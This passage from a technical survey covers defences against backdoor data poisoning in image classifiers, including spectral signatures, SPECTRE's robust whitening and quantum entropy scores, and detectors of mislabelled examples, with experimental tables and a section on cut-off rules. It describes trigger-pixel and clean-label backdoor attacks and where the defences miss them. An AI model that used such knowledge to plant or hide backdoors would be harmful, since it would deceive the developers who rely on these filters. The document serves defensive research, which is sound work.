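7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other label, then train a new network from random weights on the remaining examples.

Step 5 squares the projections because *v* and −*v* describe the same direction, so the poisoned rows can have large positive or large negative projections. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for models that many parties train jointly without pooling their data, uses the unsquared projection and flags examples far above the mean. As printed, that rule would miss the poisoned group whenever the software returned the vector that gives the group negative projections. Researchers have also applied the algorithm to models of program code, as in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*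 (2025).

### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran's group used eight pairs of original and target labels in their main experiment, choosing four by hand and four at random. Their marks were single pixels, Xs and Ls in random positions and colours, plus hand-picked pixels for planes and cars. The table shows totals from their full results for two kinds of image network.

| Network | Poisoned images per attack | Attacks | Poisoned images missed in total | Most missed in one attack |
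|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 250 | 18 | 116 of 4,500 | 57 |
| ResNet | 500 | 18 | 19 of 9,000 | 7 |
| VGG | 500 | 18 | 47 of 9,000 | 23 |

After removal and retraining, the attacks with 250 images succeeded at most 1.5 percentage points more often than on a network trained on clean data. Even in the one where the filter missed 57 images, the success rate fell from 74% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a clean network. The filter therefore did not have to find every poisoned image to remove the backdoor.

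The method could fail if the clean images under a label varied too much. To test this, the researchers merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and added marked cars to it. The filter found every poisoned image in all eight attacks. As with Chen's merged digits, the network was not trained to distinguish cats from dogs, which may have kept their representations close together.

The singular values show what the marked planes did to the "bird" class.

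| Images labelled "bird" | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds only | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and marked planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |

With the planes included, the second and third largest values are slightly higher than the two largest for the birds alone. The planes therefore added a new leading direction and left the natural ones almost unchanged.

The size of the increase also fits the variance formula. The marked planes moved the mean by 6.19. The figures are consistent with 500 planes, the number this mark needed to work reliably, and these would make up one eleventh of the 5,500 images. The planes' mean must then lie 11 × 6.19, or about 68, from the birds' mean, which adds 384 to the variance along the line between them. The variance among the birds alone is at most 285 in any direction (1,194² / 5,000).

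### When separation is guaranteed

Tran and colleagues prove a lemma that gives a sufficient condition for this to work. Let ε be the share of a label's rows that are poisoned, and suppose that neither the clean nor the poisoned rows have a variance above σ² in any direction. If the squared distance between the two groups' means is at least 6σ²/ε, some threshold on the score separates the groups with less than a share ε of each on the wrong side. The lemma therefore requires a distance of at least 11σ when 5% of the rows are poisoned, and 24.5σ when 1% are.

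The first of the proof's two parts shows that the leading direction *v* points roughly from one mean to the other. The variance along the line between the means is at least ε(1 − ε)Δ², and the variance along *v* is at least as large because *v* is the direction of largest variance. The natural spread contributes at most σ² to the variance along *v*, so most of it must come from the separation between the groups. At a poison fraction of 5% and a distance of 10.95σ, the means must lie at least 9.9σ apart along *v*.

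The proof then uses Chebyshev's inequality, under which at most 1/*c*² of any distribution lies more than *c* standard deviations from its mean. In the 5% case, the clean mean lies 0.5σ from the overall mean along *v*, and the poisoned mean lies 9.45σ away on the other side. A threshold at 4.97σ is about 4.5σ from each mean, so at most 5% of either group falls on the wrong side.

Under this guarantee, a defender who removes every row above the threshold would remove at least 95% of the poisoned rows, but half of the removed rows could be clean. This is because 5% of the clean rows is as many as the entire poisoned group.

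The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the marked planes, σ is at least √285, or 16.9, so the means were at most 4.0σ apart, while the lemma requires 8.1σ at that poison fraction. The filter still missed at most seven images in any ResNet attack with 500 poisoned images. One reason is that Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution, and real representations have fewer extreme values. The researchers also did not try to find the smallest constant that could replace 6.

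A smaller distance is enough to make the line between the means vary more than any natural direction:

| Poisoned share of the label | Distance at which the added variance reaches σ² | Distance the lemma requires |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1% | 3.5σ | 8.1σ |
| 5% | 4.6σ | 11.0σ |
| 1% | 10.1σ | 24.5σ |

Between the two distances, the lemma promises nothing, but the poison can already dominate the leading direction.

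The lemma also applies to whole distributions, not finite samples. A version for finite samples replaces 6 with 10 and needs on the order of *d* log(*n*)/ε rows, where *d* is the number of columns, *n* the number of rows and ε the poison fraction. If the unknown constant is 1, then 4,096 columns and 5% poison require about 1.1 million rows per label, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000.

### How natural variance hides the poison

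The lemma measures distance in units of the widest natural spread, which can be much larger than the spread in the direction that separates the poison. Suppose the clean rows have two columns with mean zero and standard deviations of 10 and 1. An attacker adds rows centred at (0, 8) with the same spread, making up 5% of the total. The group means are eight standard deviations apart in the second column, so the groups barely overlap. But the poison raises the variance of that column only from 1 to 4.04, compared with 100 in the first column. The leading direction is still the first column, where the two groups look the same. The poisoned rows would have to be centred about 46 away before the second column became the leading direction.

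Whitening removes this problem by dividing each column by its clean standard deviation. When the columns are correlated, whitening instead multiplies the rows by the inverse square root of the clean covariance matrix. The table gives the average spectral score of each group.

| Data | Variance of columns 1 and 2 | Clean rows' average score | Poisoned rows' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwhitened | 100 and 4.04 | 100 | 100 |
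| Whitened with the clean covariance | 1 and 4.04 | 1.2 | 58.8 |
| Whitened with the covariance of all rows | 1 and 1 | No leading direction | No leading direction |

The last row shows why the defender needs a robust estimate of the clean covariance, since whitening with the ordinary one erases the signal.

### SPECTRE

Hayase and colleagues built their method, SPECTRE (Spectral Poison Excision Through Robust Estimation), around this idea. It takes the representations under the label that the attacker is targeting and works as follows:

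1. Centre the rows and keep only their coordinates along the *k* leading directions, with *k* chosen from the data as described earlier.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean rows with a robust method.
3. Whiten all the rows with these estimates.
4. Give each row a quantum entropy score, explained below.
5. Remove the rows with the highest scores and retrain the network.

The robust estimates come from *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2017). Its algorithm for the mean assumes that the clean rows have a variance of one in every direction. The algorithm finds the direction of largest variance. If that variance is too large, it removes rows that lie farther out along that direction than a clean distribution would allow, and starts again. Once no direction has too much variance, it returns the ordinary mean of the remaining rows.

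Estimating the covariance is harder because the correct variances are unknown, so a large variance alone is not evidence of poisoning. The algorithm therefore assumes that the clean rows follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. If the squares of normal data with mean zero average m, their variance is 2m². In the second column of the example, the squares average 4.2, so their variance should be about 35. It is 209, because most values are small and 5% of them are near 8. The algorithm searches all weighted sums of squares and products of the columns for the one whose variance is largest relative to the variance expected for normal data, removes the rows where that sum is extreme, and repeats.

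This procedure needs data with mean zero, but the clean mean is also unknown. SPECTRE therefore pairs the rows, subtracts one row in each pair from the other, and divides by √2. When both rows are clean, the result has mean zero and the same covariance as the clean rows. However, pairing raises the poisoned fraction. If 5% of the rows are poisoned, almost 10% of the pairs contain at least one poisoned row.

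### Between length and a single direction

After whitening, two obvious scores for a row *h* are its squared length, which counts every direction equally, and its squared projection onto the leading direction, as in the original algorithm. With squared length in 50 dimensions, for example, natural variation in 49 directions can hide a displacement in the remaining one. Projecting onto a single direction can miss poison that is spread over several.

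Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, proposed a score between these extremes. Hayase's version is

score(*h*) = *h*ᵀ*Qh* / tr(*Q*), with *Q* = exp(α(Σ − *I*)/(‖Σ‖ − 1)).

Here Σ is the covariance of the whitened rows, both clean and poisoned, ‖Σ‖ is its largest variance in any direction, *I* is the identity matrix, and tr(*Q*) is the sum of the diagonal entries of *Q*. The exponential is a matrix exponential, which gives a principal direction with variance λ the weight exp(α(λ − 1)/(‖Σ‖ − 1)). The score is the weighted average of the row's squared coordinates along these directions.

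The number α controls how strongly the score favours directions with excess variance. When α is 0, all weights are equal, and the score is the squared length divided by *k*. As α grows without limit, only the leading direction counts. Both groups recommend α = 4, which gives the leading direction 54.6 times the weight of a direction with variance one. The leading direction then has 53% of the total weight if there are 49 other directions, each with variance one.

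The name comes from the entropy formula for quantum states, which is used here to measure how widely weight is spread over directions. *Q*/tr(*Q*) is the best compromise between capturing variance and spreading weight over many directions.

Dong and colleagues divide Σ by ‖Σ‖, whereas Hayase's version first subtracts the clean variance of one from both. The difference matters when the poison is weak. If the largest variance is 1.5, the leading direction gets 3.8 times the weight of a clean direction in Dong's version and 54.6 times in Hayase's.

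Hayase's group compared five values of α by counting the poisoned images that remained after removal. Two of the attacks spread the poison over several directions.

| Attack | α = 0 (length) | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | Leading direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 images, one trigger pixel | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| 250 images, two directions | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| 62 images, three directions | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

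In the largest attack, the poisoned images varied widely along many directions. The leading direction was 35.7° away from the line between the two means and did not separate the groups well, but almost all the poisoned rows were unusually long. In the smallest attack, only one direction stood out after whitening, and averaging over the others diluted it. A defender does not know in advance which case applies, so an intermediate value is safer.

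### Pixel triggers from 31 to 500 images

Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with the original algorithm on CIFAR-10. They added images of trucks, each with one altered pixel, to the 5,000 images labelled "deer". Each defence removed 1.5 times as many images as they had added.

| Poisoned images | Attack success, undefended | Found by original algorithm | Attack success afterwards | Found by SPECTRE | Attack success afterwards |
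|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.4% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| 62 | 33.1% | 0 | 51.9% | 59 | 0.0% |
| 31 | 7.5% | 0 | 2.3% | 30 | 0.0% |

The researchers conclude that the original algorithm fails with roughly 64 to 256 poisoned images and works with 512 or more, while SPECTRE removes the backdoor in both ranges. With 125 poisoned images, the original algorithm removed only clean ones, and the attack then succeeded more often than before. Each figure comes from a single training run, so part of that increase may be due to chance.

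Two-means clustering did worse than the original algorithm on the largest attacks, finding 375 of 500 and 54 of 250 poisoned images, even though the researchers had identified which of the two clusters contained the larger share of poison.

They then removed parts of SPECTRE to see which ones mattered. All three versions below use the quantum entropy score and differ only in the whitening.

| Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary covariance | Robust covariance |
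|---|---|---|---|
| 500, one direction | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| 250, one direction | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| 125, one direction | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| 500, three directions | 153 | 336 | 490 |
| 125, three directions | 0 | 37 | 123 |

For the weaker attacks, nearly all the improvement came from whitening with a robust covariance. Whitening with the ordinary covariance recovers part of the signal because poisoned rows can have larger norms than clean ones even when no direction has unusual variance.

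SPECTRE also found every poisoned image in all the clean-label backdoor tests where the attack success rate was above 10%. In one of these tests, 62 correctly labelled poisoned images were enough to make the backdoor work on 86% of marked test images, and the original algorithm found none of the 62.

### Where SPECTRE misses the poison

Hayase and colleagues state in their abstract that SPECTRE can completely remove backdoors whenever the benchmark attacks succeed. Their appendix, which repeats the pixel tests on nine other pairs of labels, does not fully support this. With a single trigger pixel, SPECTRE found at least 118 of 125 poisoned images for every pair. With 125 images spread over three directions, it found 122, 119, 113, 108, 47, 27, 1, 0 and 0 across the nine pairs. For the pair where it found one, the attack succeeded on 67% of test images after retraining, up from 53% before.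 More poison did not always enable SPECTRE to stop the attack. With 500 images from another pair, it found 374, and the attack still succeeded on 58% of test images.

The researchers suspect that in these cases the network merges the representations of clean and poisoned images before the layer they examined. If so, an earlier layer might still separate the two groups, which is another reason to test several layers.

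In the appendix's tests with a one-pixel trigger, the original algorithm found between 195 and 491 of 500 poisoned images, depending on the labels. Tran's group had never missed more than seven with the same type of network. Neither paper explains the difference, so a defender should plant test poisons in their own data to measure recall instead of relying on either set of figures.

### Finding the target label

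Since the defender does not know which label the attacker chose, the original algorithm removes examples from every label, so on CIFAR-10 nine of the ten labels lose only clean images. SPECTRE first tries to identify the target label. It runs its procedure for choosing the number of directions on each label, then picks the label with the highest average quantum entropy score.

That average covers all the rows, including the suspicious ones that the procedure set aside before computing the covariance. If those rows were poisoned, the covariance computed without them is close to that of the clean data, and they get very high scores. Clean rows from the edge of an ordinary class raise the average less. Hayase and colleagues report that this step identified the correct label in every attack with a success rate above 33%.

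However, the procedure always returns exactly one label. If the dataset is clean, the procedure still chooses the label with the highest average, and SPECTRE then removes clean images from it. If an attacker targets two labels, the procedure leaves one untouched. A defender would need some other evidence that a backdoor exists, or a threshold for the average score calibrated on clean data.

### Testing the guarantee

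If the clean rows come from a normal distribution, SPECTRE's robust estimator provably recovers their covariance with an error of order ε log(1/ε), whatever the corrupted rows look like. This requires on the order of *d*²/ε² rows, times a power of log(*d*/ε), where *d* is now the number of directions that SPECTRE keeps.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, 5,000 rows with a 5% poison fraction satisfy this condition for up to 0.05 × √5,000 ≈ 3.5 directions. The theorem therefore covers three directions, while SPECTRE often uses dozens. Covering 50 directions would require a million rows.

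Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, note that this measure of accuracy requires order *d*² rows even when the data contain no errors, so the *d*² in this condition is not just a weakness of the proof. For a less demanding measure, order *d* rows are enough in principle. But they prove that a broad class of algorithms, which includes most known techniques, cannot succeed with that few rows in a reasonable amount of time.

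The covariance estimator may need fewer rows than the theorem suggests, because of smaller constants or a weaker dependence on ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested it on synthetic normally distributed data with 5% corruption and up to 100 columns. With 100 columns they used 20,000 rows, far fewer than *d*²/ε², which is four million. The estimate's error was only about 0.0001 larger than that of the ordinary covariance of the clean rows. The ratio of *d*² to the number of rows was 0.5 in this test, the same as for 5,000 images and 50 directions. This makes SPECTRE's success less surprising, but only to the extent that its clean representations resemble normally distributed data.

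Diakonikolas and colleagues planted false records in genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans. Their filter removed most of the false records, but it also removed some real people's records, particularly those of people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The data included only four people from Turkey, so the filter treated their records as errors.

Estimating the mean requires far fewer rows and weaker assumptions than estimating the covariance. If the clean rows have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, a filter can estimate their mean with an error of order √ε × σ, without assuming a normal distribution. This takes only on the order of *d* log(*d*)/ε rows. By the same rough calculation, 5,000 rows with 5% corrupted would be enough for about 60 directions. But SPECTRE's whitening depends on the covariance, so this better guarantee does not apply to SPECTRE.

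Even an accurate covariance would not guarantee detection, because the poisoned rows must also be distinguishable from the clean ones after whitening. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* proves, in a simplified setting, that a training scheme with SPECTRE as its filter prevents the model from learning a backdoor, and describes this as the first theoretical justification for defences of this kind. The evidence for SPECTRE on representations from real networks is still experimental.

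## Finding mislabelled examples

A cat photograph labelled "dog" is an outlier only among the examples labelled "dog", so a detector has to examine each label's examples separately or compare them across labels. Mislabelled examples are usually far more common than poisoned ones, and they don't share a trigger. In Clothing1M, which contains over a million clothing photographs from online shops, about 38% of the labels are wrong. When errors are this common and come from several classes, it makes sense to fit the pattern of the correctly labelled examples and flag any example that fits it badly.

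### FINE

Kim, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *FINE Samples for Learning with Noisy Labels*, fit that pattern with a single direction per label. Their method works as follows:

1. Train the network for a while on all the data, then record each example's representation at the layer before the final classification step.
2. For each label, put the representations in a matrix *Z* with one row per example, and compute *Z*ᵀ*Z* without subtracting the mean.
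3. Find the main eigenvector *u* of *Z*ᵀ*Z*. This is the direction of length one for which the squared projections of the rows have the largest sum.
4. Give each row *z* the score (*u* · *z*)², which measures its alignment with *u*.
5. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores under each label. Keep the examples that probably belong to the distribution with the higher mean, and flag the rest.

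FINE and the spectral-signature algorithm both score examples by a squared projection, but FINE flags the lowest scores instead of the highest. FINE also does not centre the data, so *u* mostly reflects what the examples under a label have in common. FINE needs no estimate of the number of errors because it gets its threshold from the mixture.

In their main experiments, Kim's group trained the network for 40 epochs (passes through the data), then repeated the filtering every ten epochs and trained only on the examples it kept. Computing the eigenvectors from 1% of the data gave almost the same directions and cut the filtering time on CIFAR-10 from 20.1 seconds to 1.1.

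FINE works on one representation at a time, but a model that combines images and text has an image representation, a text representation and a fused one. *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026) describes the choice among them as an open question.

### A thousand examples labelled "dog"

Suppose 1,000 examples have the label "dog". To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every representation has length one, those of the same true class point in the same direction, and the directions of any two classes are 60° apart. The scores then depend only on how many of the examples truly belong to each class.

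| Examples labelled "dog" | Score of the dogs | Score of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 700 dogs, 100 cats, 100 deer, 100 horses | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| 700 dogs, 300 cats | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| 400 dogs, 200 cats, 200 deer, 200 horses | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 400 dogs, 600 cats | 0.59 | 0.88 |

With 300 errors, *u* stays close to the dogs' direction, and closest when the errors come from several classes. With 600 cats, *u* lies 20° from the cats' direction and 40° from the dogs', so FINE would keep the cats and flag the dogs. This does not happen when the 600 errors are divided among three classes, because the dogs are still the largest group.

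Similar classes are harder to separate even when most labels are correct. If the cats' direction were only 30° from the dogs', 300 cats would each score 0.87 and the dogs 0.98. Ordinary variation between photographs could easily hide that difference.

Kim and colleagues prove a bound for the case of two classes. Let τ be the number of wrong examples per correct one and θ the angle between the classes. With enough data, the sine of the angle between *u* and the correct direction is at most

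3τ cos θ / (1 − τ(sin θ + 3 cos θ)),

as long as the denominator is positive. If the classes are at right angles, the bound is zero whenever correct examples outnumber wrong ones. At 60°, it is below one, the largest value a sine can take, only if fewer than about 21% of the label's examples are wrong. The theorem therefore says nothing about the label with 300 cats, although *u* is only 13° off in that case.

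A developer may know which classes annotators tend to confuse. *LNL+K* (2023) describes a version of FINE that uses this knowledge by also measuring how closely each example aligns with the class the errors come from. The 600 cats would align closely with the direction found under the label "cat", provided that most examples with that label are cats. If 600 of the 1,000 examples labelled "cat" were dogs, however, the two labels would be swapped for most examples, and the developer would need examples with verified labels to tell which group was which.

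### How well FINE finds errors

Kim's group changed a share of the CIFAR-10 labels at random (symmetric noise). They reported the filter's F1 score for finding the correctly labelled examples, not the mislabelled ones. The last column below gives the F1 score of a filter that keeps everything, assuming the stated share of labels is wrong.

| Labels changed at random | FINE | Mean row in place of the eigenvector | Keeping everything |
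|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

At 20% noise, FINE is only slightly better than no filter by this measure. A filter can score 0.92 and still miss many wrong labels. For example, if a filter has 92% precision and 92% recall for correct labels, and the data has 800 correct and 200 wrong labels, it keeps 64 of the wrong ones, so its recall for wrong labels is only 68%.

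The advantage is much clearer at higher noise rates. Even with 80% of the labels changed, the main eigenvector was on average about 3° from the direction of the correctly labelled examples. This fits the worked example, because random changes spread the errors over nine other classes, leaving the correct examples as the largest group.

The researchers also tested errors between similar classes, known as asymmetric noise. They relabelled 40% of the trucks as cars, birds as planes and deer as horses, and swapped the labels of 40% of the cats and dogs. With FINE, the network reached 89.5% accuracy on correctly labelled test images. The researchers report the accuracy without a filter as 85.0% in one table and 80.1% in another. About 60% of the examples labelled "dog" were still dogs, so the test did not include a label with a majority of examples from the wrong class.

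### Robust class means and covariances

FINE's single direction does not describe how the correct examples vary around it. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels*, instead fit a normal distribution to each label's representations. They use the minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimator, which looks for the most compact group containing just over half the rows. For a label with *N* rows and *d* columns, it works as follows:

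1. Choose (*N* + *d* + 1)/2 rows at random, rounding down.
2. Compute their mean and covariance.
3. Measure every row's distance from the mean, scaled by the covariance so that directions with large natural variation count for less.
4. Keep the same number of rows as before, choosing the closest ones, and return to step 2.

The researchers stop after two passes, because further passes brought no significant improvement, and then average the covariances over all labels. The procedure combines trimming with whitening. With 5,000 rows and 500 columns, it keeps 2,750 rows and has a breakdown value of 45%. Protection is weaker for smaller classes, such as those in CIFAR-100, which contains only 500 training images per label. With 300 columns, the estimator would have to keep 400 of those images, and the breakdown value would fall to 20%.

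Their theorem also assumes that the mislabelled rows are more scattered than the correct ones. This is plausible when the errors come from many classes, but a few hundred cats labelled "dog" may cluster as tightly as the dogs.

Lee and colleagues changed CIFAR-10 labels uniformly at random and trained a network on them. They then replaced its last step with a classifier based on the fitted distributions. The table gives the accuracy on test images.

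| Labels changed at random | Original network | Ordinary means and covariance | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81.0% | 85.1% | 86.5% |
| 40% | 72.3% | 76.8% | 80.3% |
| 60% | 55.4% | 60.1% | 67.7% |

At 20% noise, most of the improvement comes from replacing the last step. The robust fit adds only 1.4 points at that level, but 7.5 points at 60% noise. Combining the classifier with others fitted to earlier layers raised accuracy at 60% noise to about 75%. The researchers attribute this to early layers learning similar features whether or not the labels are correct.

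These figures measure classification, not how many wrong labels the method finds. A detector could flag examples that lie far from their own label's mean. Kim and colleagues tested such a filter on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and report that their own method, FINE, had higher precision and recall.

### Neighbour voting

Another approach makes no assumption about the shape of each class. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (2021) describes a detector that finds an example's nearest neighbours in the representation and flags the example if its label differs from their most common one. Deep k-NN, a poison filter from the first section, uses the same idea.

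The neighbours' labels can be wrong too. Suppose the 11 nearest neighbours of a dog photograph are all dogs, but each has a 30% chance of being labelled "cat". The vote goes to "cat" 7.8% of the time. If the chance is 40%, "cat" wins 25% of the time. If the errors were spread over nine classes, any one wrong label would rarely win the vote.

Errors can also cluster within a class. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) uses 19 tabular and text datasets whose labels come from simple rules applied automatically. Such labels are least reliable in regions where the rules disagree or have poor coverage. If all the examples in such a region have the same wrong label, the vote will confirm it.

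Kim's group tested a related method called TopoFilter, which removes examples that are isolated in a graph of nearest neighbours. With 20% of CIFAR-10 labels changed at random, accuracy was 90.4% with TopoFilter, 91.0% with FINE and 87.0% without a filter. With 80% changed, TopoFilter lowered accuracy from 53.8% to 46.8%, while FINE raised it to 69.4%.

*KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels* (2020) repeats the neighbours' vote during training. It replaces labels with the result and trains the network further, so that better labels lead to better representations and more accurate votes. This loop could reinforce errors if the early votes are wrong.

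### Low-rank features during training

In September 2025, Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025), in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, brought the low-rank plus sparse decomposition into training itself. Their method, NOODLE, does the following for each batch of examples:

1. It collects the representations in a matrix with one row per example.
2. It estimates the matrix's main directions, usually as many as there are classes.
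3. It splits each row into its projection onto those directions and a residual.
4. It adds the sum of the residual lengths, multiplied by a constant, to the training loss. The loss already includes a correction for wrong labels.

The added penalty is the L2,1 norm that outlier pursuit uses.

NOODLE is designed for out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising test inputs from classes that were not in the training data. The researchers set a threshold that accepts 95% of images from familiar classes and measure the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts. With half the CIFAR-10 labels changed at random, NOODLE accepted 27.3% of unfamiliar images and the best competing method accepted 31.4%. On the least accurate labels in CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by crowd workers, NOODLE accepted 27.9%, compared with 36.3% for a network with a loss correction but no low-rank step.

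Al Azad and Ibrahim measure out-of-distribution detection and classification accuracy, so their results are not evidence that the method finds wrong labels. Its residuals are also unlikely to reveal wrong labels, because the main directions cover all the classes in a batch. A cat labelled "dog" has a small residual whether the network places it among the cats or the dogs. A detector would have to split the batch by label first, as FINE does.

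### Natural errors and the ranking of detectors

Many detectors use the network's predictions instead of its representations. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compares such detectors on random and natural label errors. Each detector had to flag exactly as many examples as there were wrong labels, so its precision equals its recall.

The table compares three kinds of score. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the example's label at the end of training. The margin compares the most probable other class with the given label, using probabilities averaged over all epochs. Confident learning uses predictions from networks that did not train on the example. The version shown here estimates how many examples with each label are mislabelled, then flags that many, choosing those with the lowest probability for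 that label.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Missed by final loss | Missed by averaged margin | Missed by confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, errors spread over all classes | 20% | 9.0% | 7.2% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-10, errors from each class go to one other | 20% | 13.3% | 6.1% | 33.1% |
| CIFAR-100, errors from each class go to one other | 20% | 49.3% | 17.7% | 63.1% |
| CIFAR-10N, combined labels | 9.0% | 33.9% | 23.4% | 37.4% |
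| CIFAR-10N, least accurate labels | 40.2% | 15.8% | 12.6% | 16.5% |
| Clothing1M | 38.3% | 32.3% | 28.4% | 38.4% |
| Food-101N, food photographs | 18.5% | 43.8% | 35.1% | 44.7% |

The margin's lead is largest when all the mislabelled examples from each class have the same wrong label. It also leads on natural errors, which Pickler and colleagues suggest often involve a few related classes too. On Food-101N, however, a loss based on averaged probabilities did better than the margin, missing 33.1% of the errors. These tests fixed the number of flags, whereas confident learning normally chooses its own. When the researchers let it do so and gave the margin the same number, the margin still missed fewer natural errors.

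Performance on random errors is a poor guide to performance on natural ones. The averaged margin found about 93% of the random errors in CIFAR-10 but only 65% of the errors in Food-101N, where 35% of the images it flagged had correct labels. In CIFAR-10N, the detectors missed a larger share of the errors that remained after combining several workers' answers, perhaps partly because those errors are harder to spot.

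Pickler and colleagues' benchmark leaves out methods based on representations, such as FINE, robust class means and neighbour voting. The closest comparison is an older one by Kim and colleagues, who replaced the loss-based filter in DivideMix with FINE. DivideMix fits a two-part mixture to the losses and trains on the suspect examples without their labels.

| Dataset | Accuracy with the loss-based filter | Accuracy with FINE |
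|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% random errors | 94.6% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 90% random errors | 76.0% | 90.5% |
| Clothing1M, natural errors | 74.3% | 74.4% |
| WebVision (a subset), natural errors | 77.3% | 77.3% |

FINE helped a lot when nearly all the labels were random, but made almost no difference on natural errors. The table reports only accuracy, so the two filters could still differ in how many wrong labels they find.

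### Difficult, ambiguous and memorised examples

A correctly labelled but unusual dog can look like an error. In the label with 700 dogs and 300 cats, the mislabelled cats score 0.46. If an unusual dog's representation points halfway between the dogs' direction and one that neither class uses, it scores 0.48, which is too close to the cats' score for FINE to separate them. On the cats' direction, the cats score 1.00 and the unusual dog scores 0.13, so this second score does separate them. Fitting another label well is therefore stronger evidence of an error than fitting no label.

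Some examples have no clearly correct label, such as a photograph that shows both a cat and a dog. A representation halfway between the two classes would score 0.91 under the label "dog", close to the 0.95 of an ordinary dog, and FINE would probably keep it. The labels of the photograph's neighbours might be evenly split, so the vote could favour either label. Someone has to look at the image and decide what the label is supposed to mean.

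Memorised errors are hard to find because the network's predictions match the wrong labels. In a dataset of human activities with 20% random errors, the final loss missed 33.9% of the wrong labels. The loss averaged over all epochs missed only 5.5%, because it included predictions from before the network had memorised them. Using predictions from networks that had not trained on the example helped less, reducing the share missed by the final margin from 31.8% to 25.7% and making the averaged margin worse.

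Memorisation also hides errors from FINE and neighbour voting, unless the representations come from a separate model. Kim's group reduce this risk by repeatedly filtering out the examples FINE flags during training, so the network stops learning from them.

These methods don't help when most of a label's examples are wrong in the same way. Among the examples people have checked, one Clothing1M class has 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones. Pickler and colleagues found that most detectors did no better than chance on this class.

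## Removing, down-weighting or relabelling what is flagged

A detector only ranks examples by how suspicious they look, so the developer still has to choose a cut-off and decide what to do with the examples above it. The same ranking can give a precision of 67% or 7%, depending on the cut-off.

### Choosing the cut-off

Tran and colleagues fix the number of removals in advance, at 1.5 times an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples. Suppose a class has 5,000 clean examples and 250 poisoned ones, and the bound is exactly 250. The rule removes 375 examples, so even a perfect ranking loses 125 clean ones and has a precision of 67%. If the developer doesn't know the target label, applying the rule to ten classes of this size removes 3,750 examples to find the same 250. Precision falls to 6.7%, and 7% of the clean data is lost. SPECTRE avoids this extra loss by first picking one label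 to filter, provided that it picks the right one.

A wrong bound makes the results worse. With a bound of 125, the rule removes 187 examples and leaves at least 63 poisoned ones. In the pixel tests described earlier, 62 poisoned images were enough for the attack to succeed a third of the time. With a bound of 500, at most 33% of the removed examples are poisoned. Hayase and colleagues varied the number of removals for three pixel attacks, knowing how many images the attacker had added, which a real defender would not. Once SPECTRE had removed that many images, further removals caught few additional poisoned ones.

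Another rule sorts the scores and cuts at the largest gap. It doesn't require an estimate of the number of poisoned examples, but the groups must be clearly separated. Suppose the clean rows' positions along the suspect direction are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the 250 poisoned rows have the same spread around 8. If the scores are squared distances from the overall mean, the highest clean score is typically about 16 and the lowest poisoned score about 23, a gap of 7. But the two highest poisoned scores, about 102 and 109, are also 7 apart, so the rule might flag only one row. Unsquared distances work better here because the gap is typically 0.8 between the groups and 0.3 between the two highest scores, though a single extreme row could still mislead the rule.

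A cut-off based on the median is more stable. It measures spread as 1.48 times the median distance from the median, which equals the standard deviation for normal data. In the same example, a cut-off at 3.5 times this spread from the median flags all 250 poisoned rows and about one clean row. A cut-off at 3.5 standard deviations from the mean would miss about 60 poisoned rows, because the poison inflates the standard deviation. The median rule requires most rows to be clean, and the developer must know roughly how far the clean scores spread. If the clean scores are not normally distributed, up to 8% of them could lie more than 3.5 standard deviations from the clean mean.

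SPECTRE's covariance filter also measures distances from a median, but it still needs an estimate of the poison fraction to set how many distant rows it allows.

Finally, the cut-off can depend on how many examples people have time to inspect. Reviewers can work down the ranking and stop when they no longer find errors. They should also check a random sample from below the cut-off. If 300 sampled examples contain no errors, the error rate among the unflagged examples is below 1% with 95% confidence. In the ten-class example, that could still mean about 460 bad examples among the 46,500 that remain.

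| Rule | What the developer must know | Effect on a clean class |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | An upper bound on the number of poisoned examples, and preferably the target label | Removes the full budget |
| Largest gap | That the two groups are clearly separated | Cuts at some gap anyway |
| Median-based cut-off | That most rows are clean, and how widely their scores spread | Removes few rows if the assumed spread is right |
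| Review limit | How many examples people can check, and whether they can recognise a bad one | Costs time but removes little |

### What down-weighting leaves in place

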